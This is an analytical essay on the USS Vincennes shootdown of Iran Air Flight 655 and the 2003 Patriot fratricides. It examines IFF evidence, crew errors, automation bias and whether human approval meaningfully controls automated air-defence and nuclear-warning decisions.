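# The USS Vincennes and Patriot Shootdowns as Evidence on Human Control of Nuclear Warning

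## How air-defence crews identify a target and what approval means

Air defence means detecting aircraft and missiles, deciding which are hostile and shooting those down. Three air-defence accidents have become standard examples in the debate about human control of automated weapons. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed 290 people. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both weapon systems had human operators, who did not prevent the launches. Commentators often cite the cases together to argue that a person's approval is a weak safeguard once a machine has assessed the threat, and some conclude that a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch is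 not enough.

Whether the cases support the claim depends on which judgements the computer made, which the crew made, and what the crew could have seen. The Aegis combat system on Vincennes and the Army's land-based Patriot system follow much the same steps but divide them differently between people and software.

### From radar return to launch

Military people call the sequence "detect-to-engage" or the "kill chain", according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021). A US specification for ships' technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, divides it into four stages: detection and entry; tracking and identification; evaluating threats and pairing them with weapons; and engaging the target and checking the result.

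Identification starts when successive radar echoes fit the path of one moving object. The computer then opens a track, a numbered record of that object's position, speed, height and course, and updates it with each new echo. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that when a Vincennes operator selected a track, the console showed all of these values and any replies from the aircraft's transponder.

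The next step is to classify the track, or judge what kind of object it is. Patriot's software does this by comparing the object's flight path and other features with stored criteria, then shows the crew a symbol for the category that fits. The Tornado's symbol stood for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

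In 1988, Aegis did not determine aircraft type. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said when he endorsed the Vincennes investigation that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Some later accounts differ. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian. Crowe's version is safer to rely on because the inquiry he endorsed had the ship's data tapes. The system held a transponder code that an airliner would send and a rising altitude, but the crew had to decide what the aircraft was.

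Identification is a separate judgement about whether the object is friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. A crew can draw on transponder replies, the aircraft's radar emissions, its position relative to known air routes, airline timetables and answers to radio calls. It can also start from a default label. Standing instructions in the Gulf required ships to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A Vincennes operator applied this written rule to Flight 655 as it crossed the coast, giving the airliner its first hostile label before anyone had assessed the aircraft itself.

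Then the crew or the computer ranks the threats. Patriot sorts its tracks and presents the dangerous ones first. On Vincennes, people largely did this themselves by watching whether an aircraft was closing, how fast, and whether it answered warnings. The rules of engagement, the orders governing when a unit may fire, required positive identification before a ship declared an aircraft hostile, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A captain could therefore lawfully fire without knowing what the aircraft was, provided its behaviour looked like the start of an attack.

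Authorisation on Vincennes belonged to two people, the captain and the tactical action officer. After the decision several hands still had to move, and the data tapes preserve the order in which they did:

- A missile operator pressed a button more than twenty times to request an illuminator, the radar beam that guides the missile at the end of its flight. The software blocked the requests because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation.
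- The coordinator kept pressing "engage" and kept getting a prompt to select a weapon.
- The captain turned the firing key at five seconds past 06:54, Greenwich time. Three seconds later the coordinator found the right button.
- The missile operator then got the illuminator, confirmed the order aloud and pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The first missile left three seconds after that.

These steps confirm that a crew intends to fire but not what the target is, so a crew that is certain of a wrong identification will pass all of them.

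Patriot needs fewer people. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a tactical control officer who identifies the track and decides, and an assistant who helps with track information and fires. He put detection at about 20 seconds, verification and identification, where the human judgement is made, at 10 to 60 seconds, and the choice of a launcher and the loading of target data at another 20. By these rough figures, the whole sequence takes between 50 and 100 seconds from first sight to launch. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, points out in *Patriot Wars* that an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

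### What a transponder reply proves, and what silence does not

The most direct electronic evidence of identity comes from IFF, short for identification friend or foe. A ship, aircraft or ground battery sends a radio question, and the transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. The system has several modes, which can run alone or side by side. American documents of 1988 number them in Roman numerals and the British summary of 2004 in Arabic ones. Four of them matter to these cases:

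- **Mode 1** is an unencrypted military code. All Coalition aircraft used it over Iraq in 2003.
- **Mode II** is also military. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could send it.
- **Mode III** serves civilian and military aircraft alike. A companion signal, Mode C, reports the aircraft's altitude.
- **Mode 4** is encrypted, so that only an aircraft with the right key can give the right answer.

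The U.S. Department of Defense investigators treated Mode 4 as the only identification mode that could settle an engagement decision by itself, and Mode III as the least reliable, because any aircraft can send it. American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use Modes I, II and III, sometimes while flying along commercial routes. They had also seen airliners change codes halfway across the Gulf. A Mode III reply could therefore come from an airliner or from a fighter posing as one. A Mode II reply is stronger evidence, but only if it came from the aircraft the operator is trying to identify. On 3 July 1988, the operator attributed a Mode II reply to Flight 655 that it had not sent.

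A correct Mode 4 reply identifies an aircraft as friendly, but a missing reply has several possible explanations. The aircraft may be an enemy, an airliner that never had the key, or a friend with a dead transponder, or the interrogator may have a fault or lack a code. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying without IFF. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Ministry of Defence summary lists a missing reply among the features by which Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles, so the broken transponder counted as evidence that the jet was a missile.

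Crews have nonetheless had orders to act on the lack of a reply. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 US Navy training manual that first warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look. Under the manual, if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy. A ship's captain may need such a rule, but it adds no information about the aircraft. Unanswered radio warnings have the same defect because, as the Vincennes investigators observed, nobody can tell whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless it replies or turns away.

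### Operating modes

Both systems let their operators decide beforehand how much of the process the computer will run. Aegis operators do this with "doctrine statements", which *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, describes as rules that set automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions. Several were active on Vincennes on the day of the shootdown. One sent IFF queries to the ship's radar tracks every minute. Another would have automatically marked an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy", but only if it was flying at 55,000 feet or higher and at 1,150 knots or more. Flight 655 was at 13,500 feet and 383 knots when the missiles reached it, so that rule did not apply.

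Patriot has one setting for identification and another for engagement. The table follows Kahn and colleagues' comparison of the two systems and adds the person's role.

| Task | Aegis | Patriot | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending IFF questions, clearing false tracks | IFF doctrine, Drop-Track doctrine | No separate setting listed | Only watches, once the rule is active |
| Identifying a track by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification | Must act: assigns the identity |
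| Identifying a track by rule | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode | May act: can question the computer's label |
| Firing with consent | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Must act: no launch without authorisation |
| Firing unless stopped | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | May act: can halt the engagement |

The last two rows differ in what happens if a distracted or doubtful operator does nothing: the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and launches in automatic mode. Bertuccelli uses the engineers' terms for these arrangements, management by consent and management by exception. Only management by consent requires approval in the ordinary sense. Management by exception gives the operator a veto, whose value depends on how much time there is to use it. Hawley adds that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few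 points at which an operator can influence the logic of an engagement once it is running. The Army accepts this against ballistic missiles because the process is too fast and complicated for a person to take part directly.

Patriot's identification and engagement settings are independent, so a crew can combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. The operator then decides whether to fire on a track that the software has already classified and labelled, and the label may be most of what the operator knows. Such a system is accurately described as "human in the loop", but the description does not specify whether the operator has enough information to make the decision.

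### Automation bias, nominal control and four conditions

Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which in severe cases continues even when the user can see contrary evidence. It leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, such as when a crew overlooks an approaching aircraft that the software has not flagged. It also leads to errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output, such as when a crew fires at a friendly jet that the software has classified as a missile. Their civilian example is the British Post Office, where trust in a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters although plenty of evidence pointed to the software. They treat the Vincennes shootdown as the reverse, an accident caused by a bias against the automation, which is a reason to doubt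 that the losses of the airliner and the two jets are three instances of the same problem.

A person has nominal control when they have formal authority to approve or refuse but no realistic chance of detecting that the assessment is wrong. This is a problem with the person's situation, whereas automation bias is a problem with how the person handles information. Even an alert and sceptical operator has only nominal control if the machine's label is the sole evidence and twenty seconds remain. An operator who has contradictory readings on the screen and time to look at them has real control, but may fail to use it. The literature often conflates the two problems, although they need different remedies. Better training and habits of checking help with automation bias, while nominal control calls for more time or an independent source of data.

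US policy has long required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but Hawley complains that nobody has ever clearly defined the term. In his experience, developers and commanders declare the requirement met when there is little more than a "warm body" at the console. He also argues that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

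The claim that human approval fails against machine error can now be put in a form that an accident either fits or does not. Four conditions have to hold:

1. A person had authority to refuse.
2. The machine's assessment was wrong.
3. Information showing the error was within reach in time.
4. The person accepted the assessment without weighing it.

An accident tests human approval only if the person had the authority to refuse. Otherwise it is about orders, or about a machine that fired by itself. If the machine's assessment was right, the person had no machine error to catch, and the accident may even be a reason to trust the machine more. The Vincennes investigators, for example, thought that the captain might not have fired had he relied on his combat system's data alone.

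Approving a mistaken identification is evidence of automation bias only if the person approving could have got information that exposed the mistake. If no such information existed, or it could not have arrived in time, the person's control was nominal, and a careful person would also have approved. Such a case still counts against approval as a safeguard, because approval could not have prevented the error, but it is not evidence that people defer to machines. The test of what information was available should be strict. A fact on a neighbouring unit's screen was not available to the person who decided, and neither was one that would have taken two minutes to fetch when the crew had one.

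The last condition is the hardest to establish. A person who compares the machine's output with other evidence and still gets the answer wrong has made an ordinary error of judgement. From outside, this looks the same as accepting the output unchecked, because both end with the same button press. Investigators must rely on testimony, which stress distorts, and on what the consoles recorded. On Vincennes, the tapes recorded the button presses of many operators but not those of the captain and his two senior advisers, so there is no record of what these three men called up on their screens before the captain turned the key.

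## What the official investigation of USS Vincennes found

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, a planner at US Central Command, reached Bahrain two days after the shootdown and signed his report on 28 July 1988. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, reviewed it on 5 August, and Admiral Crowe reviewed it on 18 August. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the report the next day. The U.S. Department of Defense report contains the three officers' differing interpretations of the same seven minutes.

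Fogarty had unusually good evidence because the Aegis computers had recorded the position of every track second by second. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, read the tapes, and their head rated the data as good as any his staff had worked with. The crew's testimony differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the discrepancy.

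The investigating officer had none of the evidence Iran could have supplied, such as the flight recorder, and the Pentagon published only a censored version of his report. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, writing as director of the Navy's history office, judges the report accurate about the shootdown but notes that the public version left out the ship's position inside Iranian waters, which Vincennes had entered in pursuit of gunboats.

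### Seven minutes

Vincennes was already in a gun battle when the airliner took off. At 06:43 Greenwich time, the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian speedboats, one of which had earlier shot at the cruiser's helicopter. At 06:50 a round stuck in Vincennes's forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its rear gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, the darkened room where the captain was directing the fight.

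Captain Will Rogers also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iranian fighters had flown during a battle in the same waters on 18 April. In late June Iran had moved at least one F-14, an American-built fighter, to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of some kind of attack over the 4 July weekend. An Iranian P-3 patrol plane was flying 62 miles to the west and could have been passing target data to an attacker. But Bandar Abbas was a civilian airport as well as an air base. Fogarty's findings list one F-14 patrol a day from there over the previous eight days, and ten scheduled civilian departures for 3 July.

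The captain's main adviser on air threats sat at his left. The official report blacks out his name, but the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* identified him as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig. Elsewhere in the room, an identification supervisor judged whose aircraft each track represented, and a tactical information coordinator passed track data to the senior officers over an internal voice circuit.

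The table follows Fogarty's timeline. Ranges are in nautical miles from Vincennes, and altitudes are the values in the ship's own system at the time.

| Time | Range | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects Flight 655 over the runway; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | about 4,000 | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor announces a Mode II reply, code 1100, and a possible F-14 |
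| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Lustig tells the task force commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | Rogers holds fire and has the fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Warnings continue; reports of a descent follow inside 15 miles |
| 06:54:05 | under 12 | over 12,370 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
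| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided (three minutes and forty seconds, according to Fogarty). Crist estimated that the captain had less than a minute to make the actual decision, as the aircraft approached a range of ten miles. Rogers did not want to wait much longer because his own missiles became less likely to hit at closer range, and Iran's Maverick missiles could reach a ship from up to 13 miles away.

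When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Lustig asked to fire, and the task force commander had already agreed. Rogers, who had the authority to approve, refused because the ship's receivers had picked up no radar emissions that would mark the aircraft as a fighter. He knew that an F-14 could fly with its radar off, but he waited for more than a minute. At that stage the human check was working as intended.

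The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, was aboard another ship at a pier in Bahrain, without a usable live data link. He agreed to the engagement because Vincennes had reported that the aircraft was an F-14 and that it was inbound, and his only instruction was to warn it first. Fogarty found that Less could not have verified either statement independently. His control was nominal in the sense defined earlier, because his approval added no independent check on the decision made aboard Vincennes.

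The warnings had little chance of reaching the pilot. Sources disagree on how many there were. Fogarty's summary gives five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, Cox gives seven and three, and the Pentagon told reporters there were twelve. The task force's briefing for arriving ships said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. The operator's warnings on the civilian frequency described the aircraft by its course, speed and position, which Fogarty thought too ambiguous for a pilot to recognise as his own. The pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency. American ships had one radio that could have reached the controllers, but they kept it tuned to the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take more than an hour.

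Rogers nevertheless treated the silence as a sign of hostility. The only Iranian aircraft that answered the ship that morning was a military plane, the P-3, whose crew said they were on a search mission and would keep clear.

### How a reply from the airfield became an F-14

The identification supervisor had two sources of IFF data. On his console, a small text display called the character readout listed the replies that the Aegis computer had matched to whichever track he selected. A separate instrument, the Remote Control Indicator, showed replies from an area set by the range gate, whether or not the computer could match them to a track. The gate did not follow a selected track, so an operator had to keep moving it by hand to continue interrogating a moving aircraft.

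From the tapes and the settings of the instrument, Fogarty reconstructed the error as follows:

1. The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas, with the range gate lying over the airfield.
2. He kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved towards the ship with the airliner, while the gate stayed where it was.
3. A military aircraft on the ground answered the ship's Mode II question with the code 1100. The weather that day had formed ducts, layers of air that trap radio waves near the surface and carry them unusually far, so a reply from the airfield could reach the ship.
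4. The indicator displayed the code, and the supervisor took it for the airliner's.
5. The ship held intelligence that Iranian F-14s used Mode II with code 1100. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit.

This is an inference, because the tapes contain no Mode II reply from anything near the airliner. Crist called the airfield explanation plausible but said the source could not be verified. Fogarty would not say which aircraft had replied, since it could have been a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14. Cox thinks an F-14 is the most likely. If he is right, the supervisor picked up a reply from a real F-14 parked on the ground and attributed it to the airliner.

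The crew made two checks, but neither removed the F-14 label. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft's transponder again and received only a Mode III reply. That should have weakened the case for an F-14 but could not rule it out, because Iranian military aircraft also sent Mode III. The supervisor had searched the airline timetable but missed the flight, which was listed for 06:20 and left 27 minutes late. Cox blames the miss on the delay, the dim light and a difference in time zones.

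Within a minute or so, the single reading spread around the ship. An officer typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large display, the information coordinator reported an F-14 by radio to other ships, and Lustig reported one to Bahrain. Several men also believed they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence room call out an F-14, which would have been independent confirmation, but the man on duty there denied it had done so. Fogarty thought the room had probably raised the first alert, but Crist would not rely on that view and traced the identification to the supervisor's announcement.

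Before operators labeled the aircraft an F-14, they had already marked it "unknown assumed enemy" under a standing order for tracks from Iran. The order covered all ten of that day's scheduled civilian departures. An operator could remove this label only by finding positive evidence that an aircraft was civilian in the few minutes it took to cross the Gulf. Crist committed to having the order corrected.

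### What the system recorded and what the crew reported

The tapes show an airliner climbing normally. Its altitude, both as measured by radar and as sent by its transponder, rose steadily from take-off, and the frigate USS Sides tracked the same climb. The Vincennes crew's reports and later testimony differed from this data.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported or recalled by crew members |
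|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II 1100 and Mode III 6675 |
| Altitude at 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, followed by a descent |
| Altitude at 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet (another man correctly recalled 11,000) |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | Mostly 6,000 to 8,000 feet, with several men recalling a descent |
| Final speed | 383 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
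| Aircraft type | None: the system could not determine it | F-14 |

Some of these errors may have arisen only later, when the men recalled the engagement. Several men, and the ship's message after the engagement, gave the airliner's altitude as 7,800 feet. Fogarty checked this figure against the tapes and found that the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. At least one supervisor had seen a correct altitude on his screen but wrongly remembered seeing it before the ship fired.

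In recorded radio warnings, the operator on the military frequency correctly read out the airliner's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000. He later testified that the aircraft had begun to descend between 25 and 20 miles from the ship. The tapes put it at 8,400 feet at 25 miles and 9,200 feet at 22, so he had been reading out rising altitudes over the same stretch in which he remembered a descent.

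Before he fired, however, Captain Rogers received a false report that the airliner was descending. Fogarty concluded that Rogers was given the correct range and altitude until about 06:53:45, when the airliner was 15 miles away. From then on the information coordinator repeatedly called out a falling altitude, by some accounts shouting. Possible reasons include stress, expectation, a misread display and a reused track number.

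The wrong speed was of limited importance because speed could not distinguish an Airbus from an F-14. According to Fogarty's findings, an Airbus of this type climbed at 350 to 370 knots and cruised at 450 to 460, while Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and reached 500 to 550 only when intercepting other aircraft. The true speed of 383 knots was about as consistent with a fighter on patrol as with an airliner near the top of its climb. Altitude was much more informative. Fogarty wrote that in the Gulf's crowded airspace it was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

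### What the captain could see

Current altitude was also the one basic measurement that the ship's main displays could not show. Four flat screens, each 42 inches square, stood in front of the captain and his senior officers. They showed a map of the surrounding sea and air, with a symbol for each track, a line for its course and speed, and room for a typed label of up to 24 characters. An operator could add coastlines and air routes.

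To find an aircraft's altitude, a crew member had to select its track and look down at the character readout on his console. Rogers did not normally use his, and told Fogarty that his operators were better trained to read it. During the last minutes, he had both his large screen and his selected track on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger, so he learned about the airliner mostly from Lustig.

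Lustig's screen also showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line. Flight 655 was inside the corridor, about three and a half miles from the centreline. Rogers believed, from the traffic he had seen, that airliners kept exactly to the centreline, and he took the aircraft's distance from it as a reason for suspicion.

One officer did suggest the correct identification to Captain Rogers. At about 06:51, he noticed the track rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The officer sat behind the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times, and was probably the one who kept the log at a worktable behind Lustig. The log-keeper had no console but could see Lustig's readout. If they were the same man, the airliner's correct altitude was on Lustig's screen three minutes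 before the ship fired its missiles.

Both reviewers said that Rogers had acted reasonably and accepted that he could not verify everything himself. He had moved his most trusted air-defence officer, Lustig, to the seat beside him to do that checking. Fogarty found that this left a less experienced officer, who acted largely as a console operator, to coordinate the ship's own air defence, while Lustig also had to report the air and surface battle to Bahrain by radio. Lustig was therefore less able to assess the track independently, which in Crist's view removed a check on what the console operators below were reporting.

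### Where the reviewers disagreed

Crist gave both errors great weight. He wrote that the ship had a "positive, authoritative identification" once the supervisor had announced the code and the crew had entered the aircraft in the system as an F-14. The air-defence team was then convinced that it was an F-14, although the Mode II signal never came back. Crist judged that the last report to the captain, that the aircraft was descending rapidly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". He blamed Lustig for passing it on, because a glance at the console in front of him would have shown the altitude increasing, and issued him a letter of censure.

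Crowe concluded that neither error had decided the outcome. He argued that without the Mode II reading, the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker might send a civilian code or none at all, as Iranian F-4s had done on 18 April. Crowe called the altitude report the most puzzling mistake of all, but he thought it unlikely to have been decisive because an aircraft even at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked the ship.

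Crist and Crowe also disagreed about how long before the firing the false altitude reports began. Crist wrote that Lustig told the captain of a rapid descent during the final minute and forty seconds. Crowe wrote that the first such report came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Fogarty's finding that the reports were correct until 06:53:45 supports Crowe, since Rogers turned the key 20 seconds later. That is enough time to look down at a readout, but very little time to notice a contradiction and persuade a captain to stop.

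Crowe's argument about the F-14 label is hard to dismiss. Fogarty listed sixteen grounds for the decision to fire. The tapes contradict the Mode II code and the descent. They also show no real turn into an attack position, because the recorded course stayed between 202 and 211 degrees after takeoff. Most of the other grounds were true. The aircraft had taken off from a shared airfield during a battle, was heading for the ship, sent out no radar signals the ship could detect and did not answer. An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas that morning would have looked the same. However, the label did make a difference in Bahrain, where Less had little other information.

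Crowe's argument that the report of a descent made no difference is weaker. Rogers had already delayed once because a single piece of expected evidence was missing, so a report that the aircraft was still climbing through 12,000 feet might have made him hesitate again. Crowe admitted that nobody could say with assurance how much the reported descent had counted. He also recommended that in future, when a captain is close to firing, Lustig's position or the ship's own air-warfare coordinator should confirm or reject important reports, "such as descending altitude", which is hard to reconcile with his argument.

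The dispute bears on the value of human approval. If Crist was right, a check that takes seconds might have saved the airliner. In Crowe's view, the ship would probably have fired even if the crew had reported every number correctly, because the standing order, the geography and the short range left so little room for another decision. Carlucci sided with Crowe, telling reporters that the errors were "not crucial" individually and did not decisively change the picture even together. On Crowe's advice, he also had Lustig's censure withdrawn.

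Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. The tapes bear him out, but the design was also part of the problem, and the recommendations in the U.S. Department of Defense report implicitly concede as much:

- Fogarty asked the Navy to consider an option for showing altitude directly on the large displays.
- He also wanted a mode in which the range gate would follow the selected track, which would have prevented the false Mode II match.
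- Crowe suggested that the large displays should at least mark an aircraft as "ascending" or "descending".
- After he and Carlucci had watched a partial reconstruction on an Aegis mock-up, Crowe called for further work to separate crucial information from the rest and put it where a captain would not have to look back and forth between screens.

Fogarty also proposed live missile training exercises in which some of the approaching drones would imitate the codes and flight profiles of airliners, close to simulated hostile targets. Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

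### The two errors and the four conditions

The F-14 label meets the first of the four conditions set out earlier, since Rogers had authority to refuse and had used it at 20 miles. It does not meet the second, because no machine identified the airliner as a fighter. Aegis did not assess the aircraft's type, and the only IFF code it held for the track was the correct one. The Remote Control Indicator displayed what was probably a genuine reply from the airfield, and a person assigned it to the wrong aircraft. The indicator's poor design made that mistake more likely.

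The third condition holds only in part. For more than three minutes the consoles showed a lone civilian code and a steady climb, which gave reason to doubt the identification but did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. Whether the fourth condition holds depends on the man. Crist found that Lustig had accepted the identification without question. The information coordinator tested it once and kept it, and Rogers weighed it against the missing radar emissions before he fired.

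The altitude report fails the second condition more plainly, because the machine was right and the crew member contradicted it. Lustig could have read the correct altitude on his console in a second or two. By Crist's account, and in effect by his own, he accepted the report without checking it. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". The tapes did not record his console, so they cannot confirm what he looked at. On this evidence he did defer without checking, but to a trusted shipmate rather than to the machine.

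## Competing explanations of the Vincennes crew's error

A full explanation of the shootdown has to cover why the crew announced an F-14, why they later reported that a climbing aircraft was descending, and why nobody corrected either error while consoles around the room showed the right figures. None of the main explanations covers all three, and some rest on claims that the ship's own data contradict.

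### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after his formal hearings had closed. He drew on their conclusions when he gave the opinion, in the U.S. Department of Defense report, that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. In this kind of distortion, called scenario fulfilment, a person who has already decided what is happening interprets new information to fit that belief and discards what does not fit.

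Fogarty applied the idea mainly to the tactical information coordinator, who called out the falling altitudes. After the identification supervisor announced the Mode II reply, the coordinator no longer doubted that an F-14 was approaching. He worried that the gun battle was distracting the senior officers, so he used "every open spot" on the internal circuit to remind them of the aircraft, and towards the end he was yelling. Fogarty thought the coordinator had also taken on a leading role because he considered the officer coordinating the ship's own air defence inexperienced and weak.

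Earlier events had shaped the crew's expectations. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement, which made clear that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among his sixteen grounds for Rogers's decision.

Scenario fulfilment explains why the late errors were in the same direction. Crew members remembered the airliner as lower and faster than it was, as an attacker would have been. The theory explains the timing of the errors less well. The coordinator was sure from about 06:50 that the aircraft was an F-14, yet Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching the captain stayed correct until 06:53:45, so belief in an attacker did not distort the figures for more than three minutes. Rising stress as the range closed could explain the delay, but then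 the theory would fit errors that began at any moment, which makes it hard to test. There is also no recording to test it against, because the list of radio circuits the ship taped that morning does not include the internal circuit that carried the false reports. Those reports survive only in the crew's memories.

Fogarty left open the simpler possibility that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or swapped the two numbers when reading his display. The coordinator's recollections fit this well. He remembered 11,000 feet at 15 miles, no change until 11 miles, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate that results when someone reads a range in miles as an altitude in thousands of feet. We don't need a theory about the unconscious mind to explain such a slip, although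 stress would make it more likely.

Three other men supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending. Their agreement would be hard to explain as a slip if each had checked for himself, but Crowe thought it unclear whether they had. At least one man who spoke of a large drop in altitude, a radar operator, had only heard about it, because his console did not show altitude.

### The reused track number

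Captain Rogers later offered a different explanation: someone on his crew had looked up the wrong aircraft. American and allied ships shared their tracks over a data link, and each track had a four-digit number so that everyone could refer to the same aircraft. Fogarty's timeline confirms that the airliner's number changed:

- **06:47:** Vincennes reports the airliner over the link as track 4474.
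- **06:48:** USS Sides reports the same aircraft as 4131. The computer on Vincennes matches the two tracks, adopts 4131 and drops 4474.
- **06:51:** The British warship HMS Manchester joins the link and transmits 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the southeast.
- **06:52:** An operator on Vincennes selects 4474 for five seconds. The system holds that aircraft at a range of 110 miles, an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. Forty seconds later, the number disappears from the system.

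The rest of the story comes from *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Dotterway, an Air Force captain, interviewed Rogers several times in 1991 and 1992. Rogers told her that when the airliner was about 20 miles away he had asked, "What is 4474 doing?" He did not know that the airliner's track number had changed, because the computer renumbered tracks without alerting anyone. An operator typed 4474 on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen. The answer described an American A-6 attack plane, descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

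The tapes establish the renumbering and the five-second look-up. The only evidence for the question and the answer is Rogers's account, and he had an obvious interest in the matter. Fogarty's published timeline mentions neither. His report rules out a related fault, in which two aircraft carry the number 4131 at once, but it does not rule out that an operator used the old number.

The speeds and altitude that crew members recalled support Rogers. Two recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the A-6's 448 but well above the airliner's 383. The radio operator on the military frequency recalled an altitude of 12,000 feet at 25 miles, close to the A-6's 11,900 but far from the airliner's 8,400. Scenario fulfilment would predict too high a speed, but not one so close to that of the A-6, which was by then using the airliner's old number.

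Dotterway went further and used statistics to argue that the crew had been following two aircraft. She plotted 18 altitudes recalled by 12 men against time and found only a modest downward trend, with a correlation of -0.488. She then removed the recollections that lay within 2,000 feet of the taped values, along with two others that seemed out of place. The correlation among the remaining nine was -0.842, and adding the A-6's reading brought it to -0.899.

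The procedure itself largely produces this result. The airliner was above 11,000 feet in its last minute, so nearly all the remembered altitudes that are far from the true one are low ones from the end of the flight. Removing the accurate altitudes therefore leaves a downward trend, whether or not anyone saw a second aircraft. Also, three of the nine altitudes are 7,800 feet, the figure that Fogarty traced to the airliner's fall after the missile hit.

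The main objection to Rogers's account is timing. The operator selected 4474 during 06:52, so the number was no longer in the system by about 06:53:45 at the latest. Fogarty found that the false reports of a descent reached the captain only after that, when nobody could have called up the A-6 under the old number. A single reading of 11,900 feet also does not show a descent, and the range of 110 miles should have revealed the mistake.

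The track number mix-up may explain the wrong speed, and it may have led someone to think the aircraft was descending. It does not explain the F-14 label, which the crew had applied two minutes earlier. Rogers told Dotterway that the track number was only part of the explanation.

### Too much trust in the machine, or too little

An operator on the Vincennes typed the F-14 label onto the large display after a shipmate announced a possible F-14, and most of the room accepted it. People debating autonomous weapons often cite the shootdown as an example of automation bias, in which the officers failed to question an advanced computer. But the officers who believed the label were relying on another person's conclusion.

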